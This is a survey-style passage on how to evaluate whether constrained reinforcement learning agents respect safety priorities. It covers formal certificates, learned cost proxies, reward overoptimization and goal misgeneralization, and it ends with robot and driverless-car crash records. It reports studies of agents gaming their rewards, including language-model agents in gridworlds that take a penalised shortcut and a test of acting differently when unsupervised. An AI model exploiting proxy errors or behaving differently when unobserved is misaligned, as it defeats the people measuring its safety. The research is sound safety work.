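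A standard problem in the annual ARCH competition for verification software uses a learned cruise controller with five hidden layers of 20 neurons each. The car in front begins to brake at 2 m/s². The software has to prove that, for the next five seconds, the controlled car keeps a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance it covers in 1.4 seconds. Several tools have proved this for starting gaps of 79 to 100 metres, but each car's initial speed varies by only 0.2 m/s, so the result is far from a proof that the controller is safe in traffic.

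Any such proof assumes that the equations for the vehicle's motion are right, that disturbances stay within stated bounds and that the starting state lies in the stated range. It does not cover what happens after the last step analysed.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can cover an unlimited number of steps. It is a function $B$ of the robot's state that meets three conditions:

- $B \le 0$ in every starting state.
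- $B > 0$ in every unsafe state.
- If $B \le 0$ now, then $B \le 0$ after the next step.

The robot starts on the safe side of the barrier and no step can take it across, so it never reaches an unsafe state. For the one-neuron controller, $B(x) = 1 - x$ is a valid barrier. It is at most −1 at the starting positions and at least 1 in the hazard. From any position of 1 metre or more, the next position is $0.5x + 0.5$, which is also at least 1 metre. This proves that the robot never reaches the hazard, which the reachability calculation could not do.

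The third condition depends on the model of the robot's motion. If the floor is so slippery that the robot slides three times as far as the controller intends, one step from 3 metres takes it into the hazard. Kwon and colleagues, whose robots faced hidden changes in friction and mass, note that learning a valid barrier typically requires an explicit model or reliable bounds on the hidden properties. If $B$ is itself a neural network, the evaluator also has to prove the conditions for every state, because checking them at even a million sampled states gives only a statistical result.

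### Shields built from a model

The shield in the diabetes study relied on predictions, while a formal shield comes with a proof that blocking unsafe actions is enough to keep the agent safe. Its designer writes a model of everything relevant to safety, such as the robot's position and speed and the location of the hazards, and marks the unsafe states. A robot that is 1 metre from a wall but needs 2 metres to brake will crash whatever it does, so the method also marks any state where every available action might lead to a marked state, and repeats this until there are no more states to mark.

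If the robot starts in an unmarked state, at least one action is certain to keep it among the unmarked states, and the shield permits only such actions. The proof holds for any policy behind the shield, including an untrained one. It assumes that the model includes every transition that can occur and that the sensors identify the current state correctly. The calculation is possible when the model has finitely many states, but the number of states grows quickly with the number of moving objects.

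### Conformal prediction

When the model is learned from data, its predictions have errors, so a shield needs a margin to allow for them. Conformal prediction sorts $t$ past prediction errors from smallest to largest and uses the one in position $\lceil (t+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$ as the margin. The next error will be within the margin with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 99 past errors and $\delta = 5\%$, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that is 12 cm, the shield should keep the robot's predicted position at least 12 cm from any hazard.

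This works for any prediction model, though a poor model has a large margin. The central assumption is that the past errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would be equally likely. Moving from a dry floor to a wet one breaks this assumption. The shield may also break it, because it changes the robot's actions and therefore its predictions. Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that adjusts the margin as new errors arrive.

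The guarantee also applies to single predictions rather than whole episodes. At $\delta = 5\%$, a 1,000-step episode could average 50 errors outside the margin. Few of them may matter, since most happen far from any hazard, but conformal prediction alone doesn't prove that an episode will be free of violations.

### Constraints and rankings

All four methods concern a single constraint. A proof that the robot never enters a hazard does show that it meets the top level of a strict ranking as well as possible, because no policy can have a cost below zero. The proof doesn't show how well the robot does on the second level, and a robot that never moves could receive the same certificate.

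To certify the second level, an evaluator also needs an upper bound on the return that any safe policy can earn. Policy C from the first section has a return of 12. If someone proved that no hazard-free policy can earn more than 13, Policy C's shortfall would be at most 1. For a small problem with a known model, planning algorithms can calculate the exact maximum. None of the methods described here supplies such a bound for a robot with continuous motion.

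Formal shields come closest to proving that an agent respects a priority ordering, because they remove unsafe actions before the learner optimizes reward. If a shield blocks only the actions that would risk an unavoidable violation, and the learner finds the highest return among the rest, the combined system is a lexicographic optimum. The shield's proof covers only safety, not whether the return is the highest possible.

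For the second level, Kwon and colleagues prove that, among policies without violations, their training objective is highest for the one with the highest return, as in a strict ranking. The objective adds to the return a safety term with weight $\alpha$, which lies between −1 and 0 and is 0 for any policy without violations. Since this term can subtract at most $\alpha$, the objective over all policies is a weighted sum and not a ranking.

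Separate certificates for ranked rules don't cover the cases where the rules conflict, which are the ones that matter most. If a car has one certificate for avoiding collisions and another for staying in its lane, it can satisfy both rules in every situation that both certificates cover, so the order of the rules makes no difference there. The order matters when the car can't do both, but then at least one certificate has to fail. A proof about the ranking would have to be conditional, showing for example that the car leaves its lane only when staying in it would cause a collision.

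### The cost function and the model

A valid proof can fail to apply to a real system if it relies on an inaccurate model of that system. Dietrich and colleagues illustrate this with a set of starting conditions from which a car can supposedly always avoid hitting the one in front. The calculation assumed braking at 8 m/s². When they simulated cars that brake at only 3 m/s², some of these starting conditions led to collisions. At 30 m/s, the weaker braking lengthens the stopping distance from 56 metres to 150. Their statistical test can detect such an error, but only if the simulator used for testing is more accurate than the model used in the proof.

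Bounds and proofs also depend on the cost function to define a violation. In the Safety Gym task where the cost function assigns no cost to hitting a vase, an evaluator would not learn whether the agent hits the vase from a barrier certificate for the hazards or from 3 million episodes without a recorded violation.

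## Comparing a proxy for the top objective with the real one

Every score in the previous sections depends on a cost signal, which may miss part of the harm it is meant to measure. Safety Gym adds 1 to the cost when the robot is inside a marked circle, but the owner of a real robot cares about damage and injuries. This cost is a proxy, a measurable substitute for something nobody can measure directly or completely. An agent can follow a priority ordering perfectly, as measured by the proxy, and still violate the ordering its designer meant.

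### Where the mismatch comes from

A designer can write the cost function by hand, as Ray and colleagues did. A hand-written cost function goes wrong when the designer leaves something out, like the vase, but anyone can read the formula and look for gaps.

A neural network can instead learn the cost from human judgments, or from demonstrations by people who respect the constraint. This is often the only practical option for harms that nobody can write as a formula, such as insulting answers. But the network may be wrong on any input, and reading its weights won't reveal where.

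An agent can also learn a proxy when the cost signal is correct. If every hazard in training lies against a wall, a robot may learn to avoid walls. Its training record would look the same as if it had learned to avoid hazards, and the difference would appear only when someone put a hazard in the middle of the floor. Inspecting the cost function wouldn't reveal the error, which is in the policy. This is the goal misgeneralisation mentioned in the section on changed conditions.

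### How much a learned cost can hide

Let $c$ be the real cost of a step and $\hat{c}$ the learned cost. On the training data, whose situations and actions follow a distribution $\mu$, the learned cost is off by $\epsilon$ per step on average. The trained policy $\pi$ visits situations and actions with a different distribution, $\nu_\pi$. If it visits none of them more than $\kappa$ times as often as the data did, then over an episode of $T$ steps

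$$J_c(\pi) - J_{\hat{c}}(\pi) = T\,\mathbb{E}_{\nu_\pi}[c - \hat{c}] \;\le\; T\,\mathbb{E}_{\nu_\pi}|c - \hat{c}| \;\le\; T\,\kappa\,\epsilon$$

The last step holds because each error's weight under the policy is at most $\kappa$ times its weight in the data. With an average error of 0.001, a $\kappa$ of 50 and 1,000 steps, the learned cost can understate the real cost by up to 50 units, which is twice the usual limit of 25.

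As an example of that worst case, suppose the learned cost is wrongly 0 when the robot touches a glass table, and the robot in the training data touched a glass table in 0.1% of steps. The error is 1 in those steps and 0 in all others, so it averages 0.001. If the trained robot's usual route runs along a glass table for 5% of its steps, it has 50 unsafe steps per episode and a learned cost of zero.

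With these numbers, an evaluator can't use the learned cost to show that the real cost is within 25, because the real cost could be as high as 50 even when the learned cost is zero. If the average error were 0.00025, the real cost could exceed the learned cost by at most 12.5, so keeping the learned cost at or below 12.5 would guarantee that the real cost is within 25.

The bound also depends on how one measures the error. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) proves a typical guarantee for learned costs, which limits the average *squared* error on outputs from the policy that gathered the data. A limit of 0.001 on the squared error is weaker than the same limit on the absolute error when the errors are smaller than 1. With $\kappa$ at 50, the squared-error limit guarantees only that the hidden cost is at most about 224.

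If the trained policy visits a situation that never occurred in the data, $\kappa$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs an extreme case, in which the training prompts for a language model give no information about the right answers to other prompts. On a new prompt, any learned yes-or-no reward is wrong at least half the time on average. Real tasks have more structure, and the paper leaves open whether a reward with more than two values would do better.

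Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A low enough error on the training distribution guarantees low regret, meaning that the policy trained on the learned reward does nearly as well as the best policy. But how low the error must be depends on how well the data cover what a policy might do. For any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow a learned reward with that error to produce a very bad policy. The same problem can arise when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, as is standard with language models.

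### Why optimisation finds the errors

Training selects for errors in the learned cost, so a factor of 50 is less pessimistic than it might seem if the errors were scattered at random and the agent came across them by chance. The agent stays away from places where the learned cost is too high and finds shortcuts that appear to have no cost where it is too low.

Suppose a robot has a cost limit of 25 and can choose among 100 routes, all with a real cost of 30. The learned cost of each route is off by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The learned cost is right on average, but about 16 routes appear to meet the limit, and the robot will choose one of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same effect in language models. A reward model may be accurate on average over the comparisons people made, while optimisation concentrates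 on outputs that the model overrates.

Even a perfect fit to human judgments can mislead an agent if people judge something other than the objective. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this in a three-state problem. The agent waits in state 1, where each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability. State 2 gives a reward of −1 per step, but from there the agent can move to state 3, collect a large reward and return to state 1. The best policy keeps cycling through the three states. People who compare situations by their prospects will rate state 2 highly, because the large reward is one step away.

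With a 10% chance of leaving state 1 and a reward of 10 in state 3, the best policy earns 0.75 per step. A reward fitted to the prospects gives 0 for state 1, 7.5 for state 2 and 9.25 for state 3. An agent that maximises the fitted reward stays in state 2 forever, because it gets 7.5 per step there and would average only 1.4 by cycling through all three states. Its real reward in state 2 is −1 per step. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the fit already has the lowest possible loss.

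### Hidden scores in gridworlds

An experimenter needs to know the real objective to compare a proxy with it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) makes this possible with small worlds that have two scores. The agent learns from a visible reward, while a hidden performance function measures how well it did what the designers wanted. The paper calls a task a specification problem if the two scores differ, and a robustness problem if they are the same and the difficulty lies elsewhere, such as in changed conditions.

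In all the worlds, the agent moves one square at a time on a grid of at most 10 by 10. Reaching the goal usually earns 50 points, and each step loses 1. In the side-effects world, a box blocks the way. On the quickest route, the agent pushes it into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it, and the hidden score subtracts 10 for this. In another world, a tile on the shortest route carries a penalty of 30. The hidden score always includes this penalty, but the visible reward includes it only in the half of episodes when a supervisor is present.

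Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both earned the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden scores. The researchers expected this because neither algorithm can infer what the reward leaves out, and they concede that one could call the test unfair to the agent. Neither algorithm had a separate constraint, so the experiment measures the effect of a bad specification, not whether an agent respects a priority ordering.

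The hidden score also combines objectives without putting one first. In the side-effects world, an agent that ruins the box and reaches the goal in five steps scores 35, while an agent that stands still for 100 steps scores −100. If protecting the box came first, standing still would be better. To measure whether an agent respects priorities, an evaluator would have to report the box penalty separately from the rest of the score.

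Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds to text and gave them to language models that had not been trained on the task. The table shows average scores in the world with the supervisor. Dividing the gap between the scores by 30 gives the number of unpunished visits to the tile.

| Model | Visible score | Hidden score | Unpunished visits per 100 episodes |
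|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.81 | 0.41 | 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.49 | 5.39 | 57 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.80 | 12.30 | 45 |

The models took the shorter route whether or not the supervisor was present, so they didn't show the failure this world was built to detect, which is behaving differently when unobserved. The visible score differs from the real one because it leaves out the penalty in about half of the episodes. The prompts gave only the grid, the agent's symbol and the available actions, so a model couldn't know at the start that the tile was forbidden.

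Çağatan and Zhao argue that missing information isn't the main explanation. In a boat race where the hidden score measures progress around a track, they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct that its task was to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached without that instruction. But the instruction closed more than half the gap between the two models, so missing information seems to have mattered a good deal.

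A good hidden score can also be misleading. One world has a tile that interrupts the agent half the time and a button that disables the interruption. The hidden score rewards agents that leave the button alone. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well, at 41.27, but it complied because it had misread the map. Its written reasoning shows that it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it on purpose.

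Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. Training increased that reward but left the hidden score unchanged or lower. The models were competent enough at the start to settle on a strategy that earned a high visible reward before they found the safe one. More detailed feedback on individual actions and prompts that encouraged exploration didn't fix this.

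Researchers don't always agree on what the real objective is, even in a gridworld. One gridworld contains an item that gives the agent a reward of 5 and then makes most of its actions random. Leike and colleagues treat this world as a robustness problem, in which the visible and hidden scores are the same. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) subtracts the 5 from the hidden score. An agent that took the item would therefore have a gap between its visible and hidden scores only in the 2026 study.

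### A goal that matches only in training

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10 and nothing else earned any, so the specification was correct. But in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

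They separated these episodes from the ones in which the agent died or got stuck. Any test of priorities needs this distinction, because an agent that falls into a pit on its way to the coin lacks skill, while one that skilfully runs past the coin is pursuing something else. They also trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in different shares of the levels, and the larger the share, the less often the agents ran past the coin. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that full randomisation wasn't necessary, because an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere.

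The share of coins collected is a poor measure of what the agent has learned, because an agent that runs to the right bumps into many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a baseline agent collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, and an agent trained in the standard way did only 3.63% better. The study suggests that even this small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, readers might take a success rate near 60% as evidence that the agent had partly learned the goal.

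*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such failures. An idealised learner with limited experience may prefer a simple policy with higher regret to a complex one with lower regret, and "run right" is presumably a simpler policy than "find the coin".

None of these agents had a cost limit. The experiments show that an agent trained on a correct signal can still learn the wrong goal. A constrained agent could learn the wrong constraint in the same way, as with the robot that avoids walls, but the experiments don't show how often this happens.

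### Costs learned from judgments and demonstrations

Constrained training relies on a learned cost mainly in language models. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues asked annotators to judge the helpfulness and harmlessness of answers separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments, then used a Lagrangian method to raise reward while keeping average cost below a limit. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the evaluation prompts.

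This is good evidence that a learned cost can reduce the harm it represents. In later rounds, people also judged answers from the improved models, so the cost model learned about the outputs that training had made common. Fresh judgments keep $\kappa$ small in the bound above.

The constraint is weaker than the result suggests. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost, but the constraint limits only the average. Nine answers with a cost of −1 can therefore offset one with a cost of 9. A model could satisfy the constraint while giving seriously harmful answers to a minority of prompts, even if the cost model made no mistakes.

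Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training pushes a learned signal too far. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, uses their chart to illustrate the problem: as the language model moves away from its starting point, the proxy score and the reference score separate. For the method that generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

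$$R_{\text{gold}}(x) = x\,(\alpha - \beta x)$$

where $x$ is the square root of a standard measure of distance from the starting model (the KL divergence), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gold score rises until $x = \alpha / 2\beta$ and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Larger proxy models and more training data delayed the fall. The gold model is itself a learned proxy for human opinion, so the experiment shows how one model's score separates from another's under controlled conditions.

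Inverse constraint learning infers constraints from demonstrations instead of judgments. It assumes that an expert is pursuing a known reward and passes up apparently better routes because of a constraint. The algorithm trains a policy to earn the reward, compares its behaviour with the expert's and raises the penalty for places that the policy visits but the expert avoids. It repeats this with the new penalty until the two behave alike. Malik, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, recovered constraints this way in simulated robot tasks and applied them to robots with different bodies or rewards.

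An expert may avoid a place because it is forbidden or because there was no reason to go there. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, point out that the method tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do. They reduce the problem by using demonstrations of several tasks that share a constraint, since experts doing different tasks will together visit more of the permitted places.

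A learned cost function that penalizes harmless behavior makes a violation score misleading in the opposite direction. The agent may record many violations while doing nothing harmful, or it may satisfy the learned constraint and give up return for no benefit.

### Training on a cost that is wrong on purpose

Training can work better with a cost function that differs from the real one. He, Zhao and Liu (2023) observed in *AutoCost* that CPO and PPO-Lagrangian don't reach zero violations in Safety Gym even when the limit is zero. Lowering the limit to −1, which no policy can meet, made CPO safe but greatly reduced its return. The change made little difference to PPO-Lagrangian.

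He and colleagues then searched for an extra cost to add to the original one. Each candidate was a neural network with 41 parameters that took input only from the obstacle sensors. They started with 50 random candidates. For each candidate, they trained one agent with CPO and another with PPO-Lagrangian, then scored the candidate by the two agents' average *original* cost. They made the next generation by applying small random changes to the best 10%. Once enough candidates led to zero violations, they chose among those by return.

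The winning cost adds a safety margin by penalising positions next to a hazard. With the Point robot, both algorithms reached zero violations in the task used for the search and in three others with different goals or obstacles. During training, the original cost fell to its limit of zero but the combined cost never did, so the agents met the constraint that mattered while violating the one they trained on.

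In the abstract, He and colleagues claim zero violations in all environments and returns comparable to the baselines, but their experiments only partly support this. Return fell for both algorithms. With the four-legged Doggo, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations, and CPO earned no meaningful return with or without the extra cost. The extra cost also wasn't a good replacement for the original cost. Agents trained on the extra cost alone committed far fewer violations, but still some.

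*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a theoretical parallel in language models. If the true reward gives partial credit to a mediocre answer, training can settle on that answer and then improve very slowly. A proxy that wrongly scores that answer low avoids the delay. AutoCost similarly assigns a cost to safe positions near a hazard, so the agent learns to stay away from the hazard's edge.

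The search worked because He and colleagues could measure the original cost for every candidate. That cost is a hand-written proxy too, and the search wouldn't make an agent any safer around a vase that it leaves out.

### Checking a cost against clinical measures

Kwon and colleagues, whose diabetes study found that safety declined with unfamiliar patients, also checked their cost function against measures doctors use. The cost function is a hand-written formula that penalizes blood glucose below 70 or above 180 mg/dL, with larger penalties below 54 or above 250. It also adds smaller terms for glucose that is rising while high or falling quickly. The clinical risk index uses a different formula.

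The two formulas can rank the same readings differently. For a patient with steady glucose, a reading of 54 has a higher cost than a reading of 250 (0.84 versus 0.49) but a lower clinical risk index (18.5 versus 22.4). An agent that has to choose between risking low glucose and risking high glucose could therefore reduce its cost while increasing the risk index.

Kwon and colleagues plotted each trained policy's cost against its risk index. They call the correlation positive in the main text but negative in the appendix. Positive is correct, since the pattern they describe in the appendix is that lower cost goes with lower risk. They give no figure for the strength of the correlation in either place.

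One algorithm, PCPO, could account for much of the correlation, because its risk index on the training patients was more than four times that of any other. As long as PCPO also had a high cost, the eight algorithms would show a strong correlation even if cost were unrelated to risk among the other seven. Recomputing the correlation without PCPO would be a more useful check.

The comparison also used only the training patients, so it doesn't show whether the cost tracks clinical risk in the unfamiliar patients. Their glucose may spend more time in the ranges where the two formulas differ. Both formulas take glucose as their input, so neither would capture a harm that doesn't show up in glucose, such as weight gain from frequent snacks.

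A mistake in the cost formula could also affect the lower objective. Most of the agent's reward comes from the predicted reduction in risk over the next two hours, calculated with the same formula. If the formula underestimates a danger, the reward does too, so the second objective can't compensate for the error in the first.

### Do constraints help when the specification is wrong?

Much of the evidence above supports the first section's objection that constraints only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost. The bound applies to costs as well as rewards, and the CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal from a correct signal.

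A strict ranking can make errors in a proxy for the top objective more harmful, because no lower objective can outweigh them. Suppose a learned cost wrongly assigns 0.01 to a harmless doorway, and the reward subtracts 1 for each broken vase. A strictly ranked robot will avoid the doorway even if the detour breaks ten vases. A robot that follows a weighted sum, with a weight of 100 on cost, will use the doorway, since the penalty is 1 instead of 10. A cost limit of 25 also leaves room for the doorway, which uses only 0.01 of it.

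In their reply, Ray and colleagues conjecture that "don't"s transfer between tasks. They also conjecture that "don't"s may be easier to learn, because dividing a specification into "do"s and "don't"s narrows what an algorithm has to search. Their experiments don't test either claim.

The evidence on transfer mostly supports them. The constraints that Malik and colleagues learned carried over to other robots and rewards, and the extra cost from AutoCost worked with tasks and obstacles that its search had not used. But these transfers were between similar simulated tasks, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their cost is tied to the features of Safety Gym. An agent with a learned rule against striking humans would have to recognise people in clothing, postures and lighting that its training data lacked.

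It is less clear whether "don't"s are *easier to learn*. Dai and colleagues found that annotators agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, which should give a learner cleaner data. But *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes learning from demonstrations theoretically and finds that learning a constraint takes more samples than learning a correction to the reward. The correction may not keep an agent safe in a new environment, however, where a transferred constraint does better. This analysis supports Ray and colleagues' claim about transfer but contradicts their claim that constraints are easier to learn.

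Their other argument for a limit, that safety has a saturation point, suggests a further advantage. Once cost is within the limit, the agent gains nothing by reducing it more, so it has no reason to exploit errors in the cost to lower it further. Gao and colleagues' experiments show why stopping early could help. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this idea in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They combined several reward models and used constraints to stop training from pushing any of them past the point where a separate evaluation score began to fall. This prevented the decline, but they needed the separate score to set the thresholds.

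A limit doesn't remove all of the pressure, because the agent is still trained to increase return. Liu and colleagues proved that the best policy reaches the cost limit whenever exceeding it would increase return. Such an agent looks for the highest-return behaviour that appears to cost 25, and underestimated costs make high-return behaviour appear to be within the limit.

Stopping at the limit can even be the less safe choice. The 100 routes show this if their real costs instead vary around 30 with a standard deviation of 5, the same as that of the errors, and both are normally distributed. A route with a learned cost of 25 then has an expected real cost of 27.5, which breaks the limit. The route with the lowest learned cost has an expected real cost of about 21. A strict ranking, unlike a limit, would push the learned cost as low as possible. This exploits the proxy's errors, but here it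 also finds routes that really are safer.

The result reverses if some routes, like the one along the glass table, have large errors, because the route with the lowest learned cost then tends to be one whose harm the proxy misses completely. Whether a limit or a strict ranking works better with a bad proxy therefore depends on the proxy's errors, which can't be determined from scores on the proxy.

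### What a certificate would need

The proofs in the previous section assume the cost is correct. Some theory adds a margin for uncertainty in the cost. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) first analyses a known cost, then extends the argument to a learned one by planning with a pessimistic estimate. This works if the real cost satisfies the paper's smoothness assumptions and the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. If the model's cost estimate for glass tables were wrong but its estimated uncertainty were low, the margin would be too small.

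To certify the real objective, an evaluator has to measure it separately, in the situations the trained policy visits. Suppose an inspector picks one step at random from each of $n$ independent episodes and checks for harm that the learned cost missed. If the inspector finds none, the 95% upper limit on such harm is about $3/n$ per step, or $3{,}000/n$ per 1,000-step episode. With 600 checked steps and no missed harm found, the limit is about 5 unsafe steps per episode. If the evaluator has also established that the learned cost averages at most 20, the real cost averages at most 25, apart from the small chance that either estimate is wrong.

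The inspector samples from the policy itself, so this calculation doesn't need $\kappa$ or the error on the training data. But the inspector must recognise the harm, and a person who watches the same sensor feed as the cost model may overlook the same glass table.

If developers use the findings to correct the cost and train again, the new policy may reach errors that the old one never did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeats this correction in rounds. Each round trains a policy on the current reward, collects feedback on its behaviour and a reference policy's, and repairs the reward where the feedback reveals a mistake. If the real return is a linear function of known features, total regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks. This guarantee covers the procedure as a whole, so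 the last policy still needs its own inspection.

An average over everything the policy does may also hide failures in rare situations. In a simulation in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a learned policy had about one-fifteenth of the regret of the best fixed alternative. Yet in 20 of the 60 situations where the correct behaviour was never to perform the task, one simulated learner broke the rule more often than the alternative did, because it had encountered those situations too rarely. To measure a particular danger, an evaluator would need to inspect enough steps from the situations where it arises, and a random sample may contain hardly any.

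## Records from physical robots and deployed systems

The previous section recommends checking what a trained policy does, which eventually requires observing it outside a simulator. Violations there are real, so an evaluator doesn't have to ask whether a simulated hazard resembles a real one. But they are also rare, because few owners would keep running a robot that often hit people.

A count of violations means little without the exposure, the amount of activity during which they could have happened. Twelve collisions a year would be a lot for one delivery robot and few for a large fleet. Some incidents also never reach the record. If $q$ is the share that does, a comparison between robots and people gives

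$$\frac{\text{recorded rate, robots}}{\text{recorded rate, people}} = \frac{\text{true rate, robots}}{\text{true rate, people}} \times \frac{q_{\text{robots}}}{q_{\text{people}}}$$

If robots log every collision and people report half of theirs, robots that are exactly as safe as people will look twice as dangerous.

A real collision happens once, under one set of priorities, so its record can't show what an agent with a different ranking would have done. In a simulator, an evaluator can return to the moment before a collision and put such an agent in the same scene. Investigators can also rebuild a real collision in software and try another ranking there, but the result then depends on the simulator.

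### Five hundred trials with a wheeled robot

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a constrained agent on a simulated TurtleBot3 and then ran it on a physical Clearpath Jackal in a laboratory with the same layout. The agent has to cross a 10-metre-square arena with eight cylindrical obstacles. Each step within half a metre of an obstacle adds 1 to the episode's cost, and the method, VIA, is designed to keep the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes within a limit of 10.

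| | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collided | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| "Safety rate", all trials | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| "Safety rate", successful trials | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| "Safety rate", trials with a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

A rate of 8% in 500 physical trials means 40 collisions. If the trials were independent, the true rate is probably between about 6% and 11%. The simulated rate is also uncertain, because its standard deviation across training runs was 4.9 percentage points. The simulator counts coming within 0.4 metres of an obstacle as a collision, so the 40 physical collisions may include near misses.

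He and colleagues conclude from the steady overall safety rate that the policy kept its safety margins on the real robot. They calculate the rate from positions along the robot's path. At each one, they work out the range of actions the policy might choose if its sensor readings were slightly wrong, sample nine actions from that range and check whether any would cause a collision in the next moment. A trial can therefore end in a collision even though 91% of its positions pass. Successful trials scored slightly higher on the physical robot and far outnumbered the others, which helped keep the overall rate level while collisions rose. For an owner who ranks avoiding collisions first, the 40 collisions are more relevant than the safety rate.

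The published results for the physical robot omit its cost, so they don't show whether it met the constraint it was trained on. They also omit collision rates for competing algorithms on the same robot. In simulation, one competitor, RCPO, had a lower average cost than VIA (1.17 against 1.52) but collided more often (4.0% against 1.7%), so average cost would have been a poor guide to collisions.

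The trials are also weak evidence about priorities because a collision ends the episode, so even a robot trained only to reach its goal would have to avoid obstacles. He and colleagues observe that the two objectives go together in this task. When they applied the constraint to the worst 90% of episodes instead of the worst 10%, the simulated robot collided more (12.0%) and reached the goal less often (86.0%). A test of the ranking would need a shortcut that saves time but passes too close to an obstacle.

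In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026), success rates were often higher on a real robot than in simulation, because the simulator varied its conditions so widely that the simulated tasks were harder. Several methods that did well in simulation still failed to transfer reliably to the real robot. Task success and constraint errors can transfer differently. *How Well do Diffusion Policies Learn Kinematic Constraint Manifolds?* (2025) describes two arms that learned from demonstrations to move a box together. Pushing the box was much harder on the real arms, which completed the task 73% of the time, but errors in the constraint on how the arms move together were similar in both settings, at 1–3 cm and 2–2.5 degrees.

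Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation, then ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training. Their theory guarantees that the agent will satisfy its constraints with high probability throughout training, but they acknowledge that the version used in these demonstrations doesn't meet some of the theory's assumptions. The guarantee therefore adds little to what a successful flight shows about that drone on that course.

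### Crash rates for driverless cars

Driverless taxis have travelled far enough for researchers to estimate rates of injury crashes. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, Kusano and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. It compares 11 types of crash with a human baseline drawn from police reports and official mileage estimates, matched by vehicle type, road type and location. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer injury crashes than the baseline (95% interval 87–99%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent, and no type was significantly more frequent.

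This study is part of Waymo's own research. In *Rise of the machines*, so far only a preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide an independent check from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They counted 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction was smaller in San Francisco, at 35%, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on only two crashes.

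Teoh and colleagues had to correct for a difference in reporting to make the records comparable. Until 2025, US regulators required companies to report even trivial contact, while human drivers often don't report crashes at all. The researchers read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of 736 incidents passed this test, including those marked "maybe". The resulting rate depends on the researchers' idea of a reasonable person.

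Waymo takes another approach. On its website, Waymo's *Safety Impact* raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report. It also weights the baseline towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The figures for San Francisco show how much such choices matter:

| Injury crashes per million miles, San Francisco | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Reduction |
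|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, to 2024 | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

The two human baselines differ by a factor of five. Correcting the lower one for unreported injuries would raise it only to about 1.9, so most of the gap must have other causes, probably including differences in the areas covered and the weighting by location. Waymo's crash rate is also higher in its own analysis, which includes minor injuries that Teoh and colleagues don't count. Waymo's 0.67 and the lower human baseline therefore measure different kinds of crash, and the 47% reduction calculated from them would be misleading. The sources agree on the direction of the difference, but its size is still in dispute.

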